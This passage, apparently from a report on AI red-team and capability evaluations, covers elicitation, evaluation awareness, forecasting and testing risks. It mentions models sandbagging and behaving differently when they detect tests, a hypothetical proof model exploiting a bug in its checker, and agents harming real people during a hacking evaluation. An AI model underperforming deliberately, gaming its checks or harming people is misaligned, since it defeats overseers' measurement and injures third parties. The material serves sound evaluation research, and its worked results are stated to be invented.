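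Better elicitation can provide far more evidence than extra trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output in 0.1% of trials with the hypothesis that it does so in 0.05%. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful output favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, compared with about 14 when the rates are 1% and 0.5%. If testers had a method that succeeded against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure of that method would favour the model being acceptable by a factor of nine. At the lower pair of rates, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful output to provide the same evidence. The method's success percentages are hard to know, and planted abilities are one of the few ways to estimate them.

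### Abilities that tests miss

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities only describes a test configuration unless it says how the testers elicited those capabilities. The record should therefore list the prompts, tools, number of attempts and fine-tuning. It should also state the measurement separately from the conclusion. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that a model's ability to spot errors inserted into a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that it could help a user rescue a failed experiment. Likewise, a model's failure to spot those errors is not direct evidence that it could not help.

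Some models can also tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple probes on six open models and found that all six represent test prompts differently from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each type, a probe at each model's best layer could tell which was the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is less clear whether this changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Most of this work concerns disposition. For capability, the worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Fine-tuning on correct answers partly addresses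 this by training the model to show what it can do.

Elicitation can't reveal a capability if nobody tests the relevant task. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that reliably provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. This was more a failure of safeguards than a new capability, but testers missed it because they hadn't tried it. The paper concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

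Testers can estimate how much they are overlooking. They could invite outsiders to use the model freely, then sort its successes into types. A standard statistical method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the chance that the next success will be of a new type as the share of successes so far whose type has appeared exactly once. If 40 of 1,000 successes are the only ones of their type, the next success has about a 4% chance of being of a new type. The estimate covers only the kinds of things the outsiders would think to try, so it works better when they come from many fields.

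### Two worked assessments

The following assessments show what a completed record might look like for a protein-structure model and for a language model trained by RL on proofs. All the test results in them are invented.

The protein model starts as an untrained network and learns to predict shapes from a database of known structures. The records show no other objective, so the prediction for step 1 holds. The developer's list for step 2 includes related tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind, because existing models of this type can do them. Suppose tests find no abilities beyond those listed. Outside biology, step 3 hardly needs a statistical test, because the model accepts only molecular sequences and returns only coordinates. Someone could still attach a new input and retrain the model on computer code, so suppose the developer tries this and finds that it learns no faster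 than an untrained network of the same design.

For step 4, the developer asks 40 specialists to redesign a harmless enzyme, and gives half of them the model. Nine of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with four of the 20 without it. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 53, so the study is too small to show whether the model helps a great deal or not at all. For step 5, the testers would have to look for biological harm directly, because tests of general ability would not measure this risk. The developer would record that the model almost certainly has no general capability, and that its value to a specialist with bad intentions is unresolved.

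The proof model fails step 1 because it began as a pretrained language model. For step 2, the developer's list contains algebra, logic and long chains of deduction. That prediction also fails, because during training the model learns to exploit a bug in the proof checker, which was not on the list. For step 3, testers give the starting model and the trained copy the same fine-tuning and 300 problems of each type.

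| Task, from nearest to furthest | Starting model | After RL on proofs | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proofs | 20% | 65% | 45 (38 to 52) |
| Proving short programs correct | 25% | 48% | 23 (16 to 30) |
| Finding flaws in unfamiliar code | 20% | 33% | 13 (6 to 20) |
| Recalling facts about chemistry | 41% | 42% | 1 (−7 to 9) |

The gain in finding flaws refutes the prediction, since even the bottom of the interval is above five points. The chemistry result doesn't confirm the prediction, because although it looks like no transfer, it is also compatible with a gain of nine points. Using 1,200 questions would narrow the interval to about plus or minus four points. If a smaller copy pretrained only on formal mathematics can't find any flaws after the same RL, then the skill depended on what the starting model knew about code.

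Step 4 gives no reassurance about the proof model, because the model is general. In step 5, the testers recover a planted ability with fine-tuning but not with prompts alone, so the developer should disregard any clean result from prompts alone. The developer would record that "trained only on proofs" is a false description of the model and an unsafe reason to skip hacking tests, and would leave the question open for chemistry.

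### Asking researchers to forecast

Developers often rely on expert opinion when their tests are no longer hard enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Such judgements would be more useful if people knew how accurate the same experts had been before.

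Existing surveys don't ask for a forecast that could be scored this way. A question that did might be: "A developer trains a pretrained 30-billion-parameter model by RL on 50,000 formal proofs and nothing else. After the trained model and the starting model get the same fine-tuning, how will their success rates at finding software flaws compare?" Respondents would split 100% probability among four outcomes: the trained model's rate is more than five percentage points lower, within five points, more than five and up to 15 points higher, or more than 15 points higher. A second version would ask about a model with no broad pretraining. The difference between a person's two answers would show whether they think the objective or the starting point matters more.

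Someone then has to run the experiment. The Brier score, which Ren and colleagues use for models, works for people too:

score = average over the options of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the option that happened and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. Suppose the success rate rises by 13 points.

| Forecaster | Fall over 5 | Within 5 | Rise over 5, up to 15 | Rise over 15 | Brier score |
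|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no transfer | 5% | 70% | 20% | 5% | 0.28 |
| Expects some transfer | 5% | 25% | 50% | 20% | 0.09 |
| Has no idea | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.19 |

A good score on one question is mostly luck. Scores on twenty or thirty questions, covering different objectives and model sizes, would start to show whose judgement about narrow training to trust. The set should include cases where nothing transfers, because otherwise people who always predict danger would appear to have good judgement.

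### Cost, burden and danger

Few academic groups could afford an experiment with four models at several sizes. A developer can start with the cheaper checks, which cover the training records and the kinds of input and output the model can handle. For a weather model, those checks might be the whole assessment. Using small models makes the later tests much cheaper, but those tests would miss any effect that appears only in large models.

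Most specialised research is harmless, and a compulsory form would probably produce the same hurried answers as the NeurIPS impact statements. It makes more sense to ask for the full procedure only when a project starts from a general pretrained model, trains with access to a computer or network, or works in a field with a known route to serious harm. Researchers can misjudge that last condition, as the company behind MegaSyn had not thought about weapons until conference organisers raised the subject. Every developer could therefore state on a short form what the system would produce if someone reversed its score.

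The tests themselves can cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a hacking evaluation, and some of them took "sustained action against real people". AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most evaluation work only after adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Fine-tuning a model to reveal a dangerous skill also creates a model with that skill, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for this kind of fine-tuning may be too sensitive to share.

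Testers can reduce these dangers by using harmless stand-ins, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, and by publishing results without the fine-tuning data. Each precaution makes the test less like a real attack. If a model fails without internet access, the testers have to record that it had none, because an attacker would have access.
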